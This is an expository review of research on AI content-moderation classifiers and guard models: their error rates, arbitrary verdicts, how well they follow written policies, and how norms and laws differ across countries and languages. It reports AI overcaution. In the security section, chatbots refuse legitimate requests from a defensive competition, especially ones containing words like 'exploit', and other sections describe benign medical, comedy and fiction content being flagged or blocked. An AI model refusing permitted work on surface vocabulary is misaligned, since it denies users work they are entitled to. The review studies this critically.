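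The audit's error rates are too dated to guide the choice of a classifier today, though its word swaps would be easy to repeat on newer models. Google's model dated from August 2023 and OpenAI's from March 2023, while the other three providers gave no date. OpenAI released its current model, omni-moderation, in September 2024, a month after the audit ended. Microsoft has replaced Content Moderator with Azure AI Content Safety, and Jigsaw is due to shut down Perspective at the end of 2026.

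### Equally accurate models that disagree

Some verdicts don't follow from any policy. When a developer trains a classifier, some of the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and both depend on a number called the random seed. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data and changed only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the published model and ran them on the same texts. The versions gave conflicting verdicts on 34% of the texts. For a second classifier, of which they kept 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

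A text counts as disputed if even one of the 35 versions labels it differently from the rest, so training more versions can raise the share of disputed texts but never lower it. On a typical disputed text, about 86% of the versions gave the same label. Gomez and colleagues therefore overstate the disagreement when they compare it to a judge who decides a third of all cases by flipping a coin. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8% of all texts, which is the more useful figure for a deployer that has one model and wants to know how often an equally good one would have decided differently.

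The classifiers were also old and fairly weak. The published model was 83% accurate on one test set but only 58 to 68% on the other three, and stronger models would presumably disagree less. But the versions sometimes disagreed on texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so hard cases don't explain all of the disagreement.

A deployer that sees only one version can't recognise an arbitrary verdict, and may look for a hidden rule where there is none.

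### What newer guard models flag and miss

In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from real policies, which brought their test closer to what a deployer wants to know. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 documents, including the rules of social networks, guidance from bar associations and the EU's AI Act. For each rule, they had language models write texts that broke it, then harmless texts on the same subject. They tested 19 guard models and services on these texts.

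On the social-media rules, the models averaged 70% precision and 48% recall. Given 100 violations and 100 permitted texts, a model with those averages would catch 48 violations and wrongly flag about 20 permitted texts. That is not very cautious, although Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models err toward missing violations rather than raising false alarms. The permitted texts were deliberately similar to violations, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

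Many of the misses come from mismatches between a classifier's built-in policy and the rules being tested. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught none of the violations of financial rules, which fall outside its four categories. OpenAI's older moderation model caught 0.4% of the cybersecurity violations, and omni-moderation caught 47%. Omni-moderation added a category for illicit advice, which probably explains much of the gain. It still caught only 15% of the violations of rules for messaging and posting platforms.

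A newer version of a classifier can be worse at enforcing some rules. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 of Meta's Llama Guard rose from 29 in the first version to 61 in the fourth, and its score on misinformation rose from 5 to 69. But its score on hate speech fell from 78 to 73 between the third version and the fourth, so a deployer that cared mainly about hate speech would have been slightly better off keeping the third.

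All these texts are synthetic, and some of those written to break a rule may not break it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge on sentences from ordinary web pages instead. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of those the guard models flagged.

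That finding is less damning than it sounds, because the students were weighing the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, and the study is largely about filtering AI training data. A text can break a chatbot's content policy and still be worth keeping as training data. The sample also contained extra cases on which the systems disagreed, and the study counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe.

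Stranisci and colleagues looked at 257,000 sentences that four older filters had let through. Intellectual property and privacy accounted for 69% of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences. For MD-Judge, 75% of flags were in a category covering toxicity and the portrayal of groups. Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics. Each model mostly flagged what its maker had chosen to look for, which points to differences in policy more than to random error.

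They also found that Llama Guard flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 96% of sentences about Central Americans, against 26% for other regions. But at least one older filter had already flagged each of these sentences. One of those filters, a list of sexual words, matched 99% of the Central American sentences, 77% of the transgender ones and 49% of the cisgender ones. The guard models may therefore have reacted to sexual vocabulary rather than to the groups, and only word swaps like those of Hartmann and colleagues could separate these explanations.

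### Medicine, security and fiction

Audits of legitimate professional content are fewer and smaller. *RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on clinician-reviewed questions about pregnancy, transcripts of TikTok videos and chatbots' answers. False alarms were rare. Omni-moderation flagged 3.6% of the questions and 0.1% of the answers. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the questions, and flagged 4.2% and 0.5% of the answers, respectively.

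OpenAI's model flagged the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence, which is an error under any policy. Llama Guard mostly flagged answers as specialised advice, a policy that doesn't suit a pregnancy service because the service exists to give medical information. Balloli and colleagues point out that nearly all the answers contained such information, so applying the category consistently would have flagged most of them. The false-alarm rate was low only because Llama Guard applied the category unevenly.

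For security work, the best figures concern chatbots that refuse requests, not separate classifiers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 requests from an authorised competition in which people defend computer systems, and the chatbots refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of comparable requests without them. A refusal triggered by vocabulary alone is an error under any policy based on what people intend to do. A provider might still defend some of the refusals, since an attacker could also claim to be in a competition and the chatbot can't check.

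Safety classifiers restrict fiction more because of their policies than because of errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier audit by Mahomed and colleagues, in which OpenAI's moderation flagged a substantial portion of 3,309 synopses that GPT models had written for 100 popular American television shows. A synopsis of a murder mystery depicts a violent death, so it fits OpenAI's definition of violence, just as the war film frame did. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians complained that they couldn't use chatbots to write sexual, dark or offensive jokes. One explained that writers need to try out bad material before deciding what to cut, and that the filter blocked it before they could decide. These are opinions from a small group, but they describe a real conflict between a general-purpose policy and a job that involves testing limits.

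None of these audits covers the charity's safer-use advice. Stranisci and colleagues include an advertisement for cannabis sweets, which Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged and Qwen3Guard called controversial. That is mildly encouraging for the charity's ban on dealing. They also cite Gomes and Sultan (2024), who found that social media platforms leave drug marketing up while removing harm-reduction material, the opposite of what the charity wants.

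General advice about whether a filter should catch more harm or raise fewer false alarms can mislead such a deployer. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, recommends that clinical tools favour catching harm and accept more false alarms. The charity's chatbot is close to a clinical tool, but a false alarm there could block a reply about naloxone when someone needs it.

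### What data would separate errors from policy

Most of these audits record only the classifier's verdict and a single label for each text. Separating errors from policy mismatches takes two labels, one under the provider's published definitions and one under the deployer's policy, both assigned by people who haven't seen the verdict.

Suppose the charity collects 100 flagged posts that its own policy allows, and readers who apply the provider's definitions agree with 70 of the flags. Those 70 are mismatches between the two policies, and a more accurate model would flag them too. The other 30 are errors that a better model might avoid. The charity can use this split to decide whether to look for a better classifier or for a different policy.

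The readers will sometimes be unable to decide, because published definitions are short. In *Lost in Moderation*, researchers with a detailed codebook were still unsure about 9 to 17% of the false alarms they read. Such cases need their own label, because forcing them into either group would hide the vagueness of the provider's text.

Word swaps can reveal some errors without policy labels, as long as the swapped word is irrelevant under every policy a deployer might hold. Arbitrary verdicts are harder to detect from outside. A provider could identify them by training several equally accurate versions of its model, then publish how often the versions disagree in each category. This would take some computing time but wouldn't reveal its training data.

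## Whether models follow the policy they are given

A deployer that finds many policy mismatches can switch to a classifier that accepts a written policy, but this helps only if the verdicts change when the policy does. A model given the charity's rule allowing safer-use advice could still flag that advice, because its training linked most talk of drugs with danger. In 2026 several research groups tested how often models fail to follow the policy they are given. One gave models a real social network's policy and compared their verdicts with people's. Others changed the policy, kept the content the same, and counted how many verdicts changed.

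### Bluesky's policy and 4,000 posts

Bluesky is a social network with unusually open data. Anyone can collect its posts, along with the labels that its moderation service attaches to them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used these data to build ModerationBench, which has four sets of 1,000 posts, many of them with images:

- random posts from March to December 2025
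- posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels such as "porn", "threat" and "rude"
- posts that closely resemble the labelled ones but that Bluesky had left alone
- posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets, universities and government bodies

Two of the researchers independently labelled every post, using Bluesky's published definitions and a codebook they had developed on a trial batch. A third settled most of the disagreements. The researchers found violations in 84% of the posts Bluesky had labelled, 35% of the lookalikes, 2 to 3% of the random posts and none of the organisations' posts.

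They also divided the policy into three parts: 242 words of label definitions (the "what"), 1,574 words of community guidelines (the "why"), and 1,198 words on the exact scope of each label and its exceptions (the "how"). Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so much of the "how" comes from Hive, a company whose image classifier supplies the scores behind six of Bluesky's labels. The researchers had Claude Sonnet turn Hive's documentation into policy points. The text representing Bluesky's policy therefore includes parts of a vendor's built-in policy. For example, one point lists visible sports bras as sexual content, so a photo of a runner could break the rule.

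The table gives results on the random posts, out of 100. Except in the first and last rows, the models received Bluesky's policy.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 9 | 42 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16 | 50 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 | 83 | 44 |
| Shieldstral | 7 | 96 | 13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22 | 88 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31 | 58 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 | 42 | 67 | 52 |
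| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55 | 67 | 60 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100 | 12 | 22 |

These percentages are based on very few violations. The paper reports that violations made up 2.7% of the random posts in one place and 2.4% in another, and the recall figures fit 24 violations better than 27. If there were 24, Gemini caught 16 and Bluesky caught 3. Catching 16 of 24 is compatible with a true recall of about 47% to 82%, so the ranking of the better models could easily change in a larger sample. The false-alarm rates are more reliable because they come from more than 950 harmless posts.

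Replacing Llama Guard's own taxonomy with Bluesky's policy cut its false alarms from about 104 to about 62, but raised the number of violations it caught only from 10 to 12. The share of the organisations' posts it flagged fell from 15% to 4%. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model from which Meta derived Llama Guard 4, caught 20 violations with about 46 false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed taxonomy makes a model hard to steer. They found that Llama Guard often missed insults and nudity even though the policy in its prompt defined both. But Scout is also much larger, which may account for some of the difference.

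Gemini, GPT-5.6, Gemma and Scout all reached an F1 of 92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. This is weak evidence that they followed the policy, because 84% of those posts were violations and a program that flagged everything would get 91.

The labels also have a weakness, since none came from professional moderators. The exceptions in the models' prompts also resemble the labellers' conventions. For example, both allow swearing that isn't aimed at anybody. The detailed rules may therefore have helped partly by telling the models how these particular labellers worked, although a written policy is meant to do roughly that.

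### Rules, reasons and examples

Models that received only the label definitions flagged far more of the random posts than the human labellers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The community guidelines also helped, but less consistently. The longer policy slowed classification only a little. Gemma 4 processed about 61 posts a minute with the definitions alone and about 49 with the full text.

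To learn which rules the models relied on, Majumdar and colleagues asked them to quote the passages behind each decision on the posts that Bluesky had labelled. Gemma 4 left 50% of the 177 rules uncited, and Qwen3.5, another open model, left 48% uncited. The models did not necessarily ignore these rules, because the researchers had picked the posts to cover nine labels, and rules on copyright or ban evasion were unlikely to apply to them. A passage that a model quotes after making a decision may also have had no effect on that decision.

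The quotations better show how two models can reach opposite verdicts from the same policy. One post reads, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence. Qwen3.5 called it safe and cited the protection of provocative political opinion. When two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in such cases, their agreement was only a little above chance (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A deployer's own staff would disagree over such cases too, so the deployer can't blame the model for the inconsistency.

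A deployer can also show a model past decisions instead of describing the rules. In one test, models received the label definitions plus ten moderated posts for each label and ten harmless ones. The moderated posts were chosen at random, for being most typical of their label, or for being most similar to the post under review. Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini reached an F1 of 59, compared with 60 with the written policy, and Gemma reached 47, compared with 52. Similar examples worked worst. Across ten models, they led to false alarms on 29% of the random posts, compared with 14% for typical examples. With similar examples, a harmless post appears next to dozens of posts like it that Bluesky had moderated, which probably makes the model more likely to flag it.

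Examples are expensive because every request has to include them. Labelling the whole benchmark with GPT-5.6 Terra cost about $63 with the full written policy and about $2,000 with typical examples. The researchers disagreed with about one in six of Bluesky's labels, so the examples also pass on Bluesky's mistakes, or at least judgments the researchers don't share. The study didn't combine examples with the detailed rules, but a small deployer with a short policy and a few memorable cases would probably want to try both together.

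### Shieldstral's two scores

Shieldstral's F1 of 13 on the random Bluesky posts is far below the 91.3 that Mistral reported in *Shieldstral* for categories the model hadn't seen in training, mostly because violations were rare among those posts. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the posts, including 23 of the 24 violations and about a third of the harmless posts. At those same two rates, its F1 would have been 84 if half of the posts had been violations, and 89 if 62% had been, as in Mistral's validation set.

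Shieldstral flagged a third of the harmless posts and Mistral Small 3.2 flagged only 8% of them, a difference that the rarity of violations doesn't explain. Majumdar and colleagues treat Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, as Shieldstral's base, but Mistral built Shieldstral on a different model with 3 billion. Size could therefore account for part of the difference here as well.

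The way the researchers ran Shieldstral probably matters more. In Mistral's test, each text came with one question. On Bluesky, each post came with ten, one for each kind of harm, and a single score above 0.5 was enough to flag it. Small error rates add up quickly under that arrangement. If every question had a false-alarm rate of 4% and the errors were independent, the share of harmless posts flagged would be

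1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

A model could thus be right about nearly every separate question and still flag a third of the site.

The input also looked unlike anything in Shieldstral's training. The "instruct" field, which normally holds a sentence or two, held the whole policy of about 3,000 words. Mistral's test also contained no harmless texts, whereas on Bluesky the model mostly has to recognise that a post is harmless.

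The 13 is therefore a fair warning to anyone who plans to paste in a long policy and keep the default threshold. It is weaker evidence of how well Shieldstral could do with a short instruction, fewer questions and a threshold tuned on real posts, because the study didn't try that.

### Changing the rule and keeping the text

ModerationBench varies how much of the policy a model receives but never uses a policy that would reverse the correct verdict. A model whose default judgments mostly match Bluesky's rules could do well without using them. A policy-flip test rules this out by presenting the same content under two policies that require different verdicts, much as CoPE's training does.

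In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models would follow a changed policy. The models included general-purpose ones from OpenAI and Anthropic and three trained specifically for safety. The researchers wrote two variants of a conventional definition of unsafe content. Under one, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, which was stricter, even neutral information was unsafe, so asking where to find help with self-harm would break the rules. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

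Removing the definition barely changed accuracy under the conventional policy. The models had apparently been applying what they had already learned, and a test that supplied a conventional policy could not have revealed this.

In a control experiment where the only forbidden subject was ball sports, most of the models classified every item correctly, so they can follow an odd rule. The exceptions included Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, which misclassified 15 to 45% of content that was harmful in the usual sense but had nothing to do with sport. Llama Guard and an NVIDIA guard model also did poorly.

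The wording of the labels mattered a great deal. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but removed every reference to safety and asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the models changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the variants. The models could evidently apply the definitions, but the word "unsafe" made them revert to the boundary they had learned in training.

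These variants are sweeping, and hardly any deployer would want them. The charity's policy departs from convention in one narrow exception, which a model might handle better or might overlook more easily. The same study also found that models adapted more readily to new facts than to new rules. When a message contained slang from after July 2024, a short explanation of the term raised F1 by 6 points on average. Such explanations should help the charity, whose users keep inventing names for drugs.

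To test whether models follow the policy they are given, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took messages that broke a rule on a list, deleted only that rule, and ran the models again. The correct verdict was now "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to it in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to follow custom policies, switched in 36%. Reordering the rules, which doesn't change the policy, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to an average of 74%.

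Li and colleagues built a competitor to DynaGuard, so they had a stake in this result, but the experiment is easy to repeat. They also found that F1 fell below 6 when they removed the whole policy, whereas Alloula's group saw no effect from removing theirs. The results probably differ because many of the rules in *LPG* come from particular businesses and regulations. Without the policy, a model can infer that a threat is forbidden, but not that a bank's chatbot must attach a disclaimer.

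Extra context in a prompt can change a model's verdicts without making them more accurate. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) used such context to steer models on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Gemma 2 corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Llama 3 changed its labels about as often as other models did, but more of its changes were wrong than right. A good test therefore has to check whether the verdicts before and after the context is added are correct, not just count the changes.

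### Changing the rule and keeping the image

Two groups have run policy-flip tests on images. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, released SafeEditBench in March. They took about 60 harmful images and used an image editor to remove only the harmful part of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled both versions under five policies. L1, the most permissive, accepts all the images. L2 permits sexual content, L3 and L4 are close to ordinary norms, and L5 forbids even a kiss.

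The table gives accuracy for L1, where there are no violations to catch, and F1 for the rest.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49 | 17 | 32 | 66 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 15 | 28 | 68 | 73 |

Llama Guard got a perfect score on L1 by flagging nothing, but it also caught no violations under L2, L3 or L5, so the L1 score is weak evidence that it followed the policy. It did catch some violations under L4, among the same images it had passed under L1, so the policy text had at least some effect.

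GLM-4V, a general-purpose model, went wrong in the other direction. It apparently flagged every image under the policy that accepted them all. Its 73 on the strictest policy is no achievement either, since 59% of the images break that policy and flagging everything would score 74. The other two models also flagged about half of the images under L1. (L1's wording reserves an exception for incitement and targeted harassment, so a strict reader could defend a few of those flags.)

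Piao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labels from one policy at a time. Ordinary fine-tuning on L1 produced a model that labeled everything safe under all five policies. Fine-tuning on L5 raised the L5 score from 70 to 84 but lowered accuracy on L1 from 47% to 41%. Reinforcement learning did less damage but also improved the scores less. A set of about 120 images is too small for fine comparisons, but these effects are large and consistent with what ModerationBench found for Llama Guard.

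*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a larger benchmark with a better measure. Its 28 policies combine seven kinds of risk, such as nudity, regulated goods and privacy, with settings such as a family service, a newsroom or a medical school. The benchmark has 265 images and 2,000 test items. Each item gives the model one image and seven policies, one for each risk, and the image is a violation if any of the seven forbids it. A nude photograph in a medical textbook might be allowed under the medical school's policy but not the family service's.

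The measure, called the Policy Shift Score, works as follows:

1. Group the items that share an image and a type of risk.
2. Within each group, list every pair of items whose correct verdicts differ.
3. Count a pair as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right.
4. Divide the correct pairs by all the pairs in the group, then average over the groups.

A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right a quarter of the time, or 25. These are the averages over the two halves of the benchmark:

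| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 20 | 2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71 | 51 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 77 | 72 |

The three existing guard models in the table do much worse than random guessing, because they nearly always give an image the same verdict whichever policy they are given. GuardReasoner's F1 does not reveal this. About half of the items are violations, so flagging everything would get an F1 of about 67 and a Policy Shift Score of 0.

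PolicyShiftGuard, the group's own model, shows that training can help a lot. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 5, and was trained on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. *SingGuard* describes a similar approach, in which developers recompute each training label under the active rules and also invent rules outside the original taxonomy. However, half of PolicyShiftBench uses policies from the same family as those in PolicyShiftGuard's training. On the other half, its accuracy drops from 86% to 70%, while Gemini 3 Flash gets 78%. PolicyShiftGuard still has the higher Policy Shift Score on that half (70 against 56), so it responds better to a change of policy than Gemini does but makes more mistakes.

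Reasoning helped some of the general-purpose models, as it did in *LPG*. It raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 19 to 30, but increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

To label the images in PolicyShiftBench, three models described each one by answering questions such as whether it contains real weapons or has a medical context, and a program applied the policy to the majority answers. Every change of label can therefore be traced to a specific rule, but a wrong description produces a wrong label. People who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with them 88 to 90% of the time, so scores in the high eighties are about as high as this test can reliably measure.

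### Exceptions and missing context

Exceptions make up much of the charity's policy, and much of large platforms' policies too. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 single rules and 92 relations between rules. One kind of relation is an exception that cancels a ban. For example, a platform may forbid images of sexual violence but allow them when someone shares them to condemn it. Another kind makes a ban apply only under some condition, such as when the poster celebrates the violence.

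The benchmark has 2,166 expert-reviewed cases, each combining an image with text. For each task, the table compares the best of ten models with two trained experts. The first three rows give F1 averaged over the possible answers, and the last row gives the share of cases.

| Task | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Say which rules apply to a case | 69 | 91 |
| Say how the rules relate to each other | 65 | 87 |
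| Say whether there is enough information to decide | 65 | 89 |
| Decide one case correctly in every context | 35 | 84 |

LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, was the best at recognising forbidden content, with an F1 of 84. But it scored 0 on exceptions that cancel a ban, where the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73. Safety training seems to have made LlavaGuard good at spotting risky images but no better at finding the policy clauses that permit them.

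That task may exaggerate the problem. Models have to name the relation between two rules in the benchmark's vocabulary, which plenty of good moderators couldn't do. The task in the last row is closer to what moderators actually do. The researchers took a case that the policy alone couldn't settle, then specified the audience (general or children) and the purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety). A model got credit only if it decided the case correctly in every version. The best model scored 35% and the experts 84%, so strict scoring can't be the main reason for the low result.

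Giving models the rules and their relations explicitly didn't help them much in judging whether there was enough information. The largest gain was under 6 points, and GPT-5.4 got about 4 points worse. This matters because most classifiers have to return a verdict even when information is missing. For example, a photo of blue pills with no caption could be an offer or a warning about a bad batch. The charity's policy treats those differently, so a volunteer would ask the person who posted it.

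### Evidence that would settle the question

Results so far suggest that a written policy changes a model's verdicts, but by less than it should, and that the size of the change varies widely between models. The best scores come from general-purpose models and from guard models trained on conflicting policies. Newer general-purpose models have come out since most of these tests, so the tests should be rerun.

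Testing this for text still requires a set of messages that people have labelled under several actual deployers' policies. Some pairs of policies should differ by only one exception, as the charity's and a stricter drug service's would. Scoring both verdicts together, as PolicyShiftBench does, would stop a model from doing well by always or never flagging. The set also needs many harmless messages to catch the kind of over-flagging that Shieldstral showed on Bluesky. If a classifier matched two people reading the same policies, that would largely settle whether it follows them.

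The pairs already exist for images, but SafeEditBench is small and PolicyShiftBench relies on machine-generated descriptions. Human labels for PolicyShiftBench under each of its policies would fix most of these problems. Neither test includes Shieldstral, which is the obvious candidate because its maker says it can follow a new policy for images as well as text.

Testing on live traffic requires far more labeled data. If 2.4% of posts are violations, researchers would have to label nearly 17,000 random posts to find 400 violations, about the number needed to measure a catch rate to within 5 percentage points. A platform could run the classifier on the same live posts with two versions of its policy, without acting on the verdicts. Its moderators would then label every post on which the two versions disagree and a random sample of the rest. The platform would have to give the classifier the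 rules those moderators actually use. It would also have to include any linked pages and the surrounding thread, because a reply that looks rude on its own may be a joke between friends. ModerationBench left out both the threads and the linked pages.

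## How norms differ between cultures, languages and countries

Suppose the charity opens its forum to users in Indonesia, keeps its policy, and gets many more complaints about the classifier's decisions. Indonesian users may judge the same posts differently from the volunteers who wrote the policy, which would call for new rules. Indonesian law may forbid something the policy allows, which would call for a country-specific exception. Or the model may understand Indonesian less well than English, and only a better model would help with that. People easily confuse these causes because each can appear as a higher error rate abroad.

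### How far people disagree about the same text

People disagree even within one country. Oesterling and colleagues studied labels from 123 raters who all lived in the United States. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited these raters from a mix of ages and ethnic groups and had each of them rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After the team dropped 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 judgments, compared with three to five in most labelling projects.

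When only a few people rate each reply, many labels depend on chance. If 40% of people would call a reply unsafe, a majority vote of three random raters will label it unsafe 35% of the time. With 104 raters, that would almost never happen.

In-house safety specialists also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The crowd was more lenient even though the team counted a rating as unsafe if the rater objected on any one of 16 criteria. A provider whose specialists write the policy may therefore be much stricter than the public in its own country.

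Differences between demographic groups were less consistent. Latino raters agreed with each other most on one measure and white raters on two others, and Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some traits matter more than others. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds of rating a new comment toxic by 1.48. If other people would call a comment toxic 40% of the time, people who had been targets would do so about 50% of the time. Having witnessed such content made people more lenient.

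For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person rated half of a list of 66 kinds of harmful post, saying how large a fine the poster should pay and how much Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately. This gave about 100 ratings per item in each country. The team then ranked the items separately for each country.

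The countries' rankings all differed but were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). Clickbait came last or next to last everywhere. Opinions varied most on the sale of marijuana, which one country ranked 43 places higher than another did. Vietnam and Indonesia took it more seriously than the other countries, and Brazil and the United States less. India and the Philippines were comparatively strict about drug use. The charity's subject is therefore especially ill-suited to a single worldwide rule.

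However, people in two countries can both want a post removed and still rank it 40 places apart, so the survey is a better guide to which posts to deal with first than to which to allow. Some of the gaps must also be noise, given 100 ratings per item and wide differences in how people think about money.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested whose judgments existing datasets match. The study drew 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries, 484 of whom relabelled 300 posts from DynaHate, a hate-speech dataset whose original annotators were mostly British. The average ratings of people from English-speaking countries correlated at 0.70 with the original labels. The correlation was 0.39 both for people from Latin American countries and for people from a group of countries the study calls African-Islamic.

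Much of that gap probably comes from the size of the groups. English-speaking countries supplied 4,025 ratings, about 13 per post, and averaging 13 people's ratings removes a lot of individual noise. The African-Islamic group supplied 234, less than one per post. If only one English-speaking volunteer had rated each post, the correlation would have been roughly 0.47, judging by how well those volunteers agreed with each other. Perspective, the toxicity classifier, matched both groups about equally poorly (0.33 and 0.29). The study is decent evidence that labels reflect the views of the people who made them, but a deployer can't use it to estimate how badly a classifier will fit users in Cairo or Lima.

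### Where the law differs

Germany and Austria require platforms to remove Holocaust denial, as Jiang and colleagues note, while American law protects it as speech. A platform can obey both laws by removing it everywhere, because the United States doesn't require private companies to carry it. A provider may therefore be tempted to build the strictest country's law into its classifier and apply it to everyone, which would prevent users in other countries from posting content that their own law allows.

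Canada licenses shops to sell cannabis and Indonesia bans it, so "picked up a few grams at the shop on my way home" describes a lawful purchase in Toronto and a crime in Jakarta. A classifier that receives only this message can't apply the word "unlawfully" in the MLCommons definition of drug crimes, because the message doesn't include the user's location.

Bluesky separates national law from its own policy. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, describe extra labelling services that the company runs for five countries to meet legal demands. Each applies automatically to anyone who connects from that country, so a post that Bluesky hides in Germany can stay visible elsewhere. Singh and colleagues counted the labels:

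| Country | On posts | On accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 66 | 2 | 68 |
| Turkey | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Brazil | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are tiny next to the 18.3 million labels that Bluesky's main service applied in 2025. But the effect in Turkey is larger than it looks from the counts, because most of the labels there hide a whole account rather than a single post. Users can't switch off the national services, and Bluesky publishes definitions for its main service's labels but not for theirs. The stream of labels is public, so outsiders can count the decisions, but they can't tell from a label whether Turkey objected to incitement or to criticism of a minister.

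When a classifier fails in another country, it may be hard to tell whether it lacks the local rule or can't process the language. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate the two. They collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions and used GPT-5 to extract the rules in the original languages. They then generated test messages in each language, without translation. Some requests plainly broke a rule, while others used professional or bureaucratic wording to hide the violation.

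The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 44% of the plain violations and 4% of the disguised ones. Yet it reached an F1 of 85 on PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test translated from ordinary English safety prompts, so it could evidently process other languages well enough to enforce familiar rules. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which received the relevant rule with each message, caught 94% of the plain violations and 72% of the disguised ones. It also flagged 27% of the permitted plain messages.

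The comparison favors gpt-oss-safeguard, because a real deployer would have to supply a whole legal code rather than just the relevant rule. Many of the rules also concern the duties of AI developers, which ordinary harm taxonomies don't cover. Still, the comparison suggests that a fixed classifier can fail abroad because it lacks the local rule, which more training in the local language wouldn't supply.

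### How much worse models read other languages

To measure the effect of language alone, a test must change the language while keeping the rules and content the same. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for ten African languages. Doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries wrote the initial questions. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question, and other models wrote one conversation that obeyed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then translated the rules and conversations into the African languages. The table gives F1 scores for seven guard models.

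| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

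Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard did better in African-language conversations when the policy stayed in English, and for the larger model the difference was 30 points. A Kenyan forum that used one of them would get better enforcement from an English policy, even if some members couldn't read it.

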